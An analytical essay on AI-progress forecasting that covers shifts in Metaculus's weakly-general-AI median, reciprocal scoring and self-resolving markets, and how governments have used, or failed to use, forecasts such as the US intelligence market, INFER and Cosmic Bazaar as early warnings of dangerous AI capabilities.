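Metaculus opened its question on weakly general AI in January 2020. The Decoder once reported a median forecast of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast in early 2020. January 2026 has passed and the question is still open. The recent figures come from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), by a user called Anthony, and from the site's lists of questions.

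| Date of forecast | Median | Middle 50% | Months until median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 | 21 |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 | 20 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | – | 24 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 | 24 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | – | 25 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | 10 |

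Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median date moved 16 months later. Even a rational forecast's median date should move later as time passes without the event. If the event has the same chance of happening every month, the expected wait stays the same, so 11 months without the event would move the median 11 months later, leaving about five months of the shift to explain.

The August 2025 forecast was spread widely enough that its median would have moved later even if users' views had not changed. Users gave a 25% chance to roughly the next four months and another 25% to dates after June 2030. As the early dates passed without a result, the late ones made up more of the remaining probability. Removing the 11 months that had passed from the August forecast, and changing nothing else, gives a median around the middle of 2029. The actual median in July 2026 was nearly a year earlier, so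 the news in between had apparently made users expect AI sooner. This estimate involves guessing the shape of the forecast between its published points, and new users who joined in the meantime may also have shifted the median.

The median then reversed direction, and by late October it was almost a year earlier than in July. Over the same period, the median for general AI moved from October 2032 to November 2030. The release of GPT-6 Astra during those three months may be the reason.

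Augenblick and Rabin's test requires following the probability for a fixed date. The chance of weakly general AI by 19 April 2027 was 50% in August 2025, about 32% in June 2026 and about 40% in October. The movement, which is the sum of the squared changes, is 0.18² + 0.08², or about 0.04. This is four times the fall in uncertainty, which went from 0.25 to 0.24. The excess is weak evidence against the forecasts, because Augenblick and Rabin advise against using the test on data with a total movement below 3, more than 70 times the movement here.

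The question's rules may also have delayed the date. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, claimed in February 2026 that AI had met three of the question's four conditions and only a classic Atari game remained. If he is right, the date depends partly on when someone tests a leading model on that game.

### Was the news new?

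Metaculus's October figures don't include the reaction to a METR report published on 5 November. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its AI was improving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for an AI that could take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027.

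In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks AI is likely to speed up but argues that many people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their own pace. If the report mostly confirmed the companies' claims, anyone whose forecast jumped three years in response had been wrong to ignore them. But companies have reasons to exaggerate, so confirmation from outsiders does add some evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland's colleague, had put only about a 4% chance on the acceleration that later appeared in benchmarks and other data. Anyone who found it that surprising should have revised their forecast substantially.

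Outsiders can't easily judge whether three years was the right amount. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

An earlier revision is easier to check because it listed its reasons. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. After new METR results, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the 80% time horizon he thought such an AI would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A reader can accept the new data and still doubt that he should have lowered this requirement.

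### Paying people to predict each other

Unpaid forecasters may not work hard on a question about 2050, and a prize for accuracy would come too late to motivate them. Reciprocal scoring addresses this by paying them to predict other people's forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide people with good records into two separate groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast, with bigger prizes for closer predictions. If everyone expects the other group to do careful, honest work, the best strategy is to do the same.

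Strategies other than careful forecasting can also win the prize. Suppose the question is how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. If everyone expects everyone else to write zero without thinking, zero wins. Karger and colleagues argue that one participant whom everybody knows to be conscientious can prevent this, if the others expect careful work to lead them all to the same answer. They also suggest keeping the teams anonymous, so that friends can't agree on answers, and judging people's written reasons.

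Their experiment used ten questions on subjects such as Covid cases, the weather and oil prices, all with answers due within four weeks. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. Prizes depended on the real outcomes in one group, on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters in another, and on a random draw in the third.

| Basis of the prizes | Error of best guesses | Error of full ranges |
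|---|---|---|
| Real outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters' forecasts | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |

These are medians on a standardised scale, where lower is better. Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring on best guesses and slightly worse on full ranges. Both beat the random draw. People spent about the same time on the survey under either system.

This is good evidence that people will work to match an expert panel, but it is weaker evidence for questions about 2050, because the superforecasters in the experiment were competing for prizes based on real outcomes. In a long-range tournament, both groups would only be predicting each other. The researchers tried that with two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters, who estimated how 13 Covid policies would affect American deaths. The teams converged on similar recommendations, which Karger and colleagues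 think hold up well in hindsight, but nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy the government didn't adopt.

Convergence is also what a shared error would produce. Suppose a forecaster believes AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2035, but expects the other group's median to be 30%. If she cares about the truth with weight a and about the prize with weight b, and both penalties are squared errors, her best answer is

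(a × 60% + b × 30%) / (a + b)

If the prize matters nine times as much to her, she will answer 33%. Karger and colleagues reply that people have little reason to expect bias from forecasters with strong records. That is reasonable for most subjects but not for AI, where superforecasters have repeatedly been too cautious. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* cites a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. A forecaster who had learned from such mistakes would still earn more by giving an overly cautious answer again.

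Intersubjective scores, which compare people's forecasts with each other instead of with outcomes, may be more useful for choosing forecasters. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell skill from luck, and suggests that such scores could identify promising people sooner. The accuracy of their later forecasts would then show whether they were good choices.

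### Markets that settle themselves

A self-resolving market applies a similar idea to forecasters who arrive one at a time. In the design by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, each person sees all the earlier forecasts and adds their own. After each forecast the market has a fixed chance of closing, say 5%, so it lasts for 20 forecasts on average. The last few people get a flat fee. Everyone else earns money according to how much they moved the forecast towards the final one, r:

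payment = r ln(q / p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

Here p is the previous forecast and q is the forecaster's own. Someone who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% gains 0.17 points if the final forecast is 80%, and loses 0.17 if it is 40%. The final forecast should be the best available stand-in for the truth, because whoever makes it has seen all the others. Nobody knows in advance who will be last, and those near the end gain nothing by distorting their answers. If everyone repeats the starting forecast, they all earn nothing.

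Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that participants are perfectly rational, start from the same beliefs, and each have separate evidence. The last assumption is doubtful in AI forecasting. If 20 people have all studied the same METR graph, the twentieth adds little information to the first, and a misleading graph would mislead them all in the same direction. Each would still make money by moving the forecast towards the shared mistake.

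Srinivasan and colleagues describe earlier experimental tests of related methods as few, with mixed results. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which got 75% of the outcomes right. Its organisers settled it on the final prices because the replications were taking too long. But the paper points out that the traders had thought they were betting on real results, so the market can't show how people behave when they know that only the final price counts. The paper argues that a market with no real outcome to pay out on is a bubble.

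AI forecasters may eventually allow a more direct test. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* identifies only one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, and it tested human forecasters. The paper's ideal experiment is for researchers to remove all knowledge of recent history from an AI and then ask it to predict what came next. They could score a 25-year forecast immediately, provided they could be sure that no knowledge of the outcome remained in the AI.

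## Using forecasts as an early warning for governments

In February 2020, a Metaculus forecast led a writer for Asterisk to cancel a trip that would have left him stranded when Covid spread. He had one decision to make, and if the forecast had been wrong, he would only have missed the trip. A government responding to similar warnings about AI has to act through departments, budgets and laws, which are slow, and has to justify spending money on dangers that may never arrive.

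### What a warning needs

Suppose a government worries about AI models that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. To use forecasts as an early warning, officials first have to define the event, for example as any model passing a named test. They also need a threshold, such as a 15% chance of this happening within three months, and an action to take when the forecast crosses it, such as requiring power companies to install overdue security fixes.

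The lead time, the interval between the warning and the event, has to be long enough for the government to act. If officials take two weeks to check the forecast and four to agree on a response, and the power companies need eight weeks to install the fixes, the government needs 14 weeks. A forecast that gives 13 weeks' warning is too late for that plan, however accurate it is. Ministers also need to know how often the forecast will cross the threshold when no event follows, or they may stop believing it after the first false alarm.

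A warning threshold only works if the forecast is a number. American intelligence standards define "likely" as 55% to 80%, a range that Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022) consider far too wide in *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*. When they asked policy experts what probability "moderately likely" meant, most answers fell between 50% and 75%. With a threshold of 60%, a forecast of "moderately likely" would trigger a warning for some of those experts but not for others.

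Questions with a fixed deadline give poor early warnings because their probabilities fall as the deadline approaches, even if the underlying risk stays the same. If an event has a 5% chance of happening each quarter, its chance of happening by the end of the year is 18.5% in January, 14.3% in April and 5% in October. A government that set its warning threshold at 15% would get a warning in January but not in April. A question that always covers the next three months avoids this problem, but somebody has to keep reopening it and finding forecasters.

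### Most alarms are false

Suppose that 5% of quarters come just before a dangerous jump in what AI can do. A warning signal catches 80% of these jumps, and it also goes off in 10% of the other quarters. That sounds like a good signal, but only about 30% of its alarms are right:

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 30%

For example, out of 400 quarters, 20 precede a jump, and the signal goes off in 16 of them. It also goes off in 38 of the 380 quarters that don't precede a jump, so 16 of its 54 alarms are right.

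The signal is still informative. The chance of a jump is 30% after an alarm and about 1% (4 out of 346) without one, compared with 5% overall. Whether a government should respond depends on what the response costs and how much damage it prevents. Suppose a response prevents $200 million of damage if a jump follows and achieves nothing otherwise. The table gives the total cost over the 400 quarters, which is the cost of the responses plus the damage that a response would have prevented.

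| Cost of one response | Never respond | Respond to alarms | Respond every quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $4,000 million | $854 million | $400 million |
| $20 million | $4,000 million | $1,880 million | $8,000 million |
| $100 million | $4,000 million | $6,200 million | $40,000 million |

If a response costs $20 million, responding to every alarm costs less than half as much as ignoring them all, even though 70% of the alarms are false. If it costs $1 million, acting every quarter is cheaper than waiting for an alarm. If it costs $100 million, the government should ignore the alarms. The signal is useful only when a response costs between about 1% and 30% of the damage it prevents, which in this example is roughly $2 million to $59 million.

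A government could still use the signal to trigger the expensive response if it checked each alarm first. Suppose it tests the leading AI models after every alarm, and the tests confirm 90% of the real dangers and wrongly confirm 10% of the false ones. The tests would confirm about 18 of the 54 alarms, 14 of them correctly. Using the $100 million response would then cost about $2,940 million in total, excluding testing, so it would beat doing nothing as long as each round of testing cost less than about $20 million. This assumes that errors in the tests are unrelated to errors in the forecast. If both rely on the same faulty benchmark, testing adds little.

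Nobody knows the real rates for AI. If the chance of a dangerous jump were 5% each quarter, it would take 25 years on average to see five. If the signal predicted four of the five, its true hit rate could still be anywhere from 28% to 99%. Officials could test it sooner on smaller, more frequent events, such as benchmark records, but a signal that predicts those well may not predict rare disasters.

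Watching more indicators also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a department follows 20 independent indicators, and each goes off by mistake in 10% of quiet quarters, at least one will go off in about 88% of quiet quarters. Someone who wants to raise the alarm can usually find an indicator that supports doing so, so the department should choose its indicators in advance.

### Money that a forecast releases

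Committing money in advance is one way to make sure that somebody acts on a forecast. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, a post by a writer at Sentinel, which tracks the risk of large catastrophes, gives the example of a promise to release $100 million once an AI-enabled cyberattack has done more than $1 billion of damage. Sceptics can agree to this because, if they are right, they will never have to pay. The post suggests releasing money earlier, when a trusted forecast puts the probability of such an attack at 5%, 50% or 75%.

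The promise would probably cost much less than $100 million. If a rational forecast starts at p, the chance that it ever reaches a higher level h is at most p / h. For example, a forecast that starts at 1% has at most a one-in-five chance of ever reaching 5%. If it reached 5% more often than that, and the event followed in 5% of those cases, the event would happen more than 1% of the time, which contradicts the starting forecast.

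| Level the forecast reaches | Greatest chance of reaching it from 1% | Share of these alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 95% |
| 50% | 2% | 50% |
| 75% | 1.3% | 25% |

A government that released $10 million at 5%, $40 million more at 50% and the last $50 million at 75% should therefore expect to spend at most about $3.5 million. The first $10 million would nearly always go on a false alarm, so it should pay for things that are useful anyway, like testing or planning. These figures assume that the forecasters are calibrated. If they overreact to news, the forecast will reach 5% more often and the government should expect to spend more.

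A forecast can also rise past every threshold at once. A week before the Omicron variant hit, Kalshi's price for a surge in German Covid cases was 3%, so even a 5% threshold would have given a health ministry less than a week's notice.

### From the Pentagon's market to an internal one

American governments have tried to use forecasts like these for decades. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, developed the Policy Analysis Market, in which people would have traded futures on geopolitical events. It closed in 2003, the year it was due to start, because of a controversy over betting on national security. The critics objected to the idea of the market, so its closure is not evidence of whether its prices would have been accurate.

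The next attempt avoided that problem by using points instead of money and keeping the public out. The Intelligence Community Prediction Market opened in 2010 on the US government's classified network, where about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts. One person interviewed for *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) estimated that analysts cited the market's output in only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports over roughly ten years.

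No agency took on the market permanently. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, had helped launch it but saw its own job as developing methods, not running a permanent service. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates analysis across the agencies, took it over for a while and then handed it back. The market's funding ran out in 2020.

IARPA also ran a forecasting tournament, called ACE, from 2010 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project won it. Its researchers trained people to forecast, put them in teams and gave more weight to the forecasts of the best, known as superforecasters. Ciocca and colleagues report that the project beat the internal market by 25% to 30%, a figure from an interview with Philip Tetlock, who co-led the project. None of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to put this kind of forecast into finished intelligence reports,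 although the agencies circulated the project's training course.

Poor accuracy probably doesn't explain why analysts neglected the internal market. A 2018 comparison found that the market was more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* (Mandel, 2019) disputes this because the reports didn't contain probabilities, so five outside analysts had to infer them after giving their own forecasts on the same questions. But even if the market was only as accurate as the reports, it offered a second opinion that was easy to get, and analysts hardly used it.

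Samotin and colleagues asked 25 national security professionals how to turn such projects into permanent programmes. They sorted the answers by the obstacles they implied, and an answer could count towards several obstacles.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics, such as analysts having no reason to use the tools | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
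| Not knowing how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| Tools that were hard to use | 8% |
| Methods that people couldn't see into | 8% |

Some analysts had reasons to avoid the forecasts. In a crowd forecast, a junior analyst's opinion counts as much as a senior one's, and a record of probabilities lets everyone see who was wrong. One former analyst thought the market was for bored people without real jobs, and admitted, "I truly did not know it was valuable at all."

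Another interviewee said that few important foreign policy decisions depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That is often true. If a response is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 10%, both numbers lead to the same decision. But a rise from 5% to 20% would change the decision, and nobody had told the forecasters what these thresholds were.

Many interviewees thought the forecasts needed a powerful sponsor who would ask to see them. Sixty percent also favoured requiring analysts to mention the forecasts and explain any disagreement with them, though others feared that analysts would do so only as a formality. All the interviewees already knew about the programmes, and many had links to them, so they may have viewed the forecasts more favourably than a typical official would. Businesses have had similar trouble. *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets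 or forecasting tournaments*, by a former member of the Good Judgment Project, notes that most of the few organisations that set up their own forecasting projects have abandoned them.

### Programmes that asked about AI

The early American programmes mostly covered politics and war, but a few dealt with technology. FUSE, which ran from 2010 to 2016, searched scientific papers and patents for signs of new technologies, and ForeST (2013–15) used a crowd to forecast developments in science. CAUSE tried to predict cyberattacks from public data.

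Foretell was more directly about AI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, designed it to connect questions that a crowd can answer with questions that policymakers care about. CSET described three ways that US–China relations and the AI industry might develop over five years. It broke each scenario into near-term signs and found a measurable quantity for each. These included US–China trade and the size of the Defense Department's AI grants, according to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020). About 1,000 people made the forecasts. The early results pointed towards two scenarios, both with rising tension and more military spending on AI research.

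CSET also checked whether the crowd could predict when a quantity would depart from its past trend. This is the right test for an early warning, because a government can extend a trend line itself. CSET thought the first results were promising, but only 16 such questions had resolved.

In January 2022, Foretell became part of a larger government-backed programme, INFER, run by a University of Maryland laboratory. INFER's first topics were AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and climate change. RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, took over the platform in 2024 and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

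RAND (2024) describes several uses of the forecasts. A team studying China's ability to make advanced chipmaking machines compared the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND's own analysts, and a member of the team said the results would help inform proposals for keeping the United States ahead in AI. An unnamed part of the US government asked about China's AI technology and possible crises in Syria and the South China Sea. RAND doesn't name a decision that changed as a result. Some may have, since agencies rarely explain what persuaded them, but a review written to show the programme's impact would have been a good place to mention one.

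In May 2025 the programme still aimed "to become the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy questions" (RAND, 2025). It has since shut down, and the closing notice gives no reason. RAND's archive preserves 409 questions and about 200,000 forecasts from 3,433 people.

Britain's equivalent, Cosmic Bazaar, opened in April 2020. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) reports that it attracted 1,300 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries in its first year, though only about 200 took part regularly. They worked on 30 to 40 questions at a time, used only public information, and competed in rankings. By February 2023 the programme had 2,000 forecasters. That month, Cosmic Bazaar and INFER agreed to ask their forecasters the same questions on AI and other technologies, and to look for disagreements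 and early warnings, according to INFER (2023).

Ciocca and colleagues present Cosmic Bazaar as a model for the United States, mainly because many people across many departments use it. They say this variety probably makes it more accurate, but they give no scores. The number of forecasters also isn't evidence that ministers read the forecasts.

| Programme | Years | Questions on AI | Known readers | Known effect |
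|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Analysis Market | 2003 | No, geopolitics | None | None |
| US internal market | 2010–20 | Mainly geopolitics | Intelligence analysts | 10 to 20 citations in reports |
| Foretell, INFER and RAND | 2020 to after May 2025 | Yes | Researchers, some US officials | Contributed to research, no named decision |
| Cosmic Bazaar | From 2020 | Yes, some from 2023 | British officials and intelligence analysts | No decision made public |

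Kalshi's Covid markets, by contrast, had a public price but no official sponsor, and no institution seems to have used them. A former Metaculus employee writes in Asterisk that Metaculus has had little more success with institutions, despite more than ten years of well-calibrated forecasts. Neither a government owner nor a public price was enough by itself to get the forecasts used.

### What governments use now

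In July 2026 the British government's Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, the government's most recent official exercise on the future of AI. It sets out five scenarios for policymakers to test their plans against. They range from slow progress that causes less disruption than people expect to a rapid take-off, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026).

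Officials accept scenarios more easily than probabilities, because a department can ask whether its plan would survive all five futures without first agreeing how likely each one is. But a scenario can't serve as a warning until somebody decides which observable events would show that it was coming true. Foretell's method was to identify such events, so the British scenarios could be the start of a warning system if Cosmic Bazaar's forecasters forecast the signs of each one.

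In the United States, RAND has moved from running a platform to advising analysts on method. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) presents forecasting as an addition to methods intelligence analysts already use, including scenario planning. This aim is modest, but it addresses the complaint that forecasting threatens existing expertise.

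The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes a new forecasting programme for the US intelligence agencies. Policymakers would have a simple way to request a forecast, and somebody would later review whether the forecasts had influenced decisions. The review would be the most valuable part, because a few well-documented successes might do more to persuade officials than another study of accuracy. The Washington think tank CNAS (2017) had already recommended building predictions into a decision-making framework.

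Officials could also read the prices on public markets. Asterisk counted 2,821 markets on risks such as wars, epidemics and bank failures, with a median trading volume of $82,000, and journalists regularly quote the prices. But a danger usually has to be in the news before enough people will trade on it. Asterisk therefore finds these markets useful for monitoring known risks but sees no evidence that they detect new ones. A government worried about AI would also want to detect new risks, since the most dangerous ability may be one that nobody has written a question about.

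### Two tests in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic published the results of cybersecurity tests on Claude Mythos Preview. In September, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a critical rating for cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale. A government would want to know about both events early, and several public forecasts of AI progress have readings from before and after them.

One market did move between late March and mid-April, when Manifold's traders raised the probability of a very high Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026 by 12 percentage points. An early warning should come before the measurement changes, and this rise came before any new model had appeared on Epoch AI's list of record-holders. But Anthropic's results came out in the same month, so the traders may have been reacting to them. The market was also about general ability, so an official couldn't have learned from the rise that the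 danger was hacking.

LEAP's panel underestimated the pace of AI progress. METR's 8 May result for Mythos Preview was close to the 80% time horizon that the panel's median expert expected by the end of the year. An official who relied on the panel would have thought they had until December to prepare for models not much more capable than one that already existed.

Between June and July, before Astra came out, Metaculus's median dates for its two versions of general AI moved in opposite directions. An official looking at the two dates in July would have had no clear reason to prepare for a dangerous model in September. By late October both dates were much earlier, but Astra had come out since the July reading, so it is unclear from these readings whether forecasters anticipated the model or responded to it.

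Forecasters had given a more useful warning much earlier. At the beginning of 2025, respondents to AI Digest's survey expected AI to get much better at the Cybench hacking problems within a year, and thought OpenAI would probably raise its cybersecurity rating to high. The rating did go up, and the Cybench score rose even further than they expected. Even though the Cybench forecast was too low, a government that read the survey would have had more than a year to improve its defences before Mythos Preview's results, although the survey couldn't provide a date on which to act.

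Company disclosures were more specific. Astra's rating specified the model and the danger, and OpenAI raised its rating from high to critical in steps, so a government that had tied its preparations to the high rating would have had months to carry them out. The weakness is that the company runs the tests, chooses the categories and decides when to publish. OpenAI had already removed persuasion from its list of risks in 2025, so outsiders could no longer use a persuasion rating as a warning.

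Outside testing is more independent but can be slow. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic before publishing their November report on the company's faster progress. The companies had already described how fast they were moving, while even Daniel Kokotajlo had thought such an acceleration very unlikely. On that question, a government would have learned most by reading the companies' claims early and sending someone to check them.

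These are only a few cases, and none of the forecasts was directly about whether a dangerous cyber ability would appear in the next three months. A well-funded forecasting question about that might have done better. For now, a government that wants a few weeks' notice would probably get more from seeing companies' test results before launch than from any public forecast. Forecasts look more useful a year or more ahead, when there isn't yet a model to test and the government is deciding which tests to build.

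### When people react to the alarm

Officials who start watching a forecast may respond to every small change. Thin markets and small crowds move for no good reason, and a minister who acts on a price one week looks foolish when it falls the next. A simple defence is to wait until the forecast has stayed above the threshold for two weeks. If random noise pushes it above the threshold in 10% of weeks, and half of these false alarms last into a second week, waiting halves the number of false alarms. It also uses up a week of lead time, which matters if the government already needed 14 weeks.

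A more serious worry is that companies will try to manipulate a forecast that triggers regulation. Suppose an alarm would delay a company's new model by three months and cost it $10 million. Suppose also that the market uses Hanson's formula, in which a larger b makes the price harder to move, and that the true chance of the event is 30%. Each time the company pushes the price from 30% down to 10%, it can expect to lose about $154 if b is $1,000. If other traders corrected the price every day, holding it down for three months would cost around $14,000, far less than the delay. With b at $1 million, it would cost around $14 million, which is more than the delay.

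A regulator shouldn't rely on a small market, and the sponsor of a large one must accept that it could lose nearly $700,000 per question. A company could also influence the outcome without trading, by delaying a test or choosing a setup that makes its model look weaker. The usual remedy is to combine the forecast with independent tests and to prevent any one company's published score from deciding the outcome. This makes manipulation harder, but a company that controls access to its models will always have some influence.

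*Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* warns that people could use forecasts as propaganda by asking leading questions of a sympathetic crowd that has nothing to lose by being wrong. A government can reduce this risk by choosing the questions and the forecasters before it knows the answers.

The most awkward problem arises when the forecast is good and everyone knows the government will act on it. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI-enabled attack happens. The attack has a 40% chance of happening if the government does nothing and a 10% chance if it acts, and the government acts whenever the contract's price reaches 25 cents. If the price is 40 cents, the government will act, so the contract is worth only 10 cents. If the price is 10 cents, the government won't act, so the contract is worth 40 cents.

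The price can settle only at the threshold itself, with traders unsure whether the government will act. If r is the risk without action, s the risk with action and t the threshold, the chance of action that makes the price correct is

(r − t) / (r − s)

If the risk of an attack is 40% without action and 10% with it, a price of 25 cents implies that the chance of action is (40 − 25) / (40 − 10), or 50%. If the risk were 80% without action and 20% with it, the same price would imply a 92% chance of action. Officials could not tell from the price which case they faced, just when they most needed to know.

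Real governments are less predictable than this, so prices would probably be distorted rather than useless. One remedy is a contract on whether an attack will happen if the government does nothing, with every bet refunded if it acts. But officials may know things that traders don't. Suppose the risk without action is equally likely to be 60% or 20%, and only officials know which. They act in four out of five of the high-risk cases and in none of the others. The average risk if they never acted would be 40%, but attacks happen in only 27% of the cases where they do nothing, so a $1 contract would be worth 27 cents.

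Tying the alarm to something the response doesn't change would be safer. Making power companies fix their software lowers the chance of a successful attack, but it hardly affects whether an AI model will pass a hacking test by June. A forecast of the test result can therefore trigger the response without undermining itself. Stricter measures, such as delaying a model's development, would bring the problem back because they would also make a pass by June less likely.

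Preventing harm also makes a warning system look worse than it is. In the earlier example, 16 of the 54 alarms came before real jumps. If the government's response prevented the harm in 12 of those cases, the public would see 54 alarms and only four disasters, and might conclude that 93% of the alarms had been pointless. Recording what the tests found after each alarm would give the government evidence to show its critics, even when no disaster followed.

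Attackers can respond to forecasts too. If forecasts lead governments to prepare for AI-assisted biological weapons, an attacker may choose something else. The Sentinel writer therefore recommends funding both defences against the dangers on the list and teams that can respond quickly to emergencies nobody has seen before. Such teams would also be useful if forecasters correctly predicted when a threat would arrive but not what it would be.
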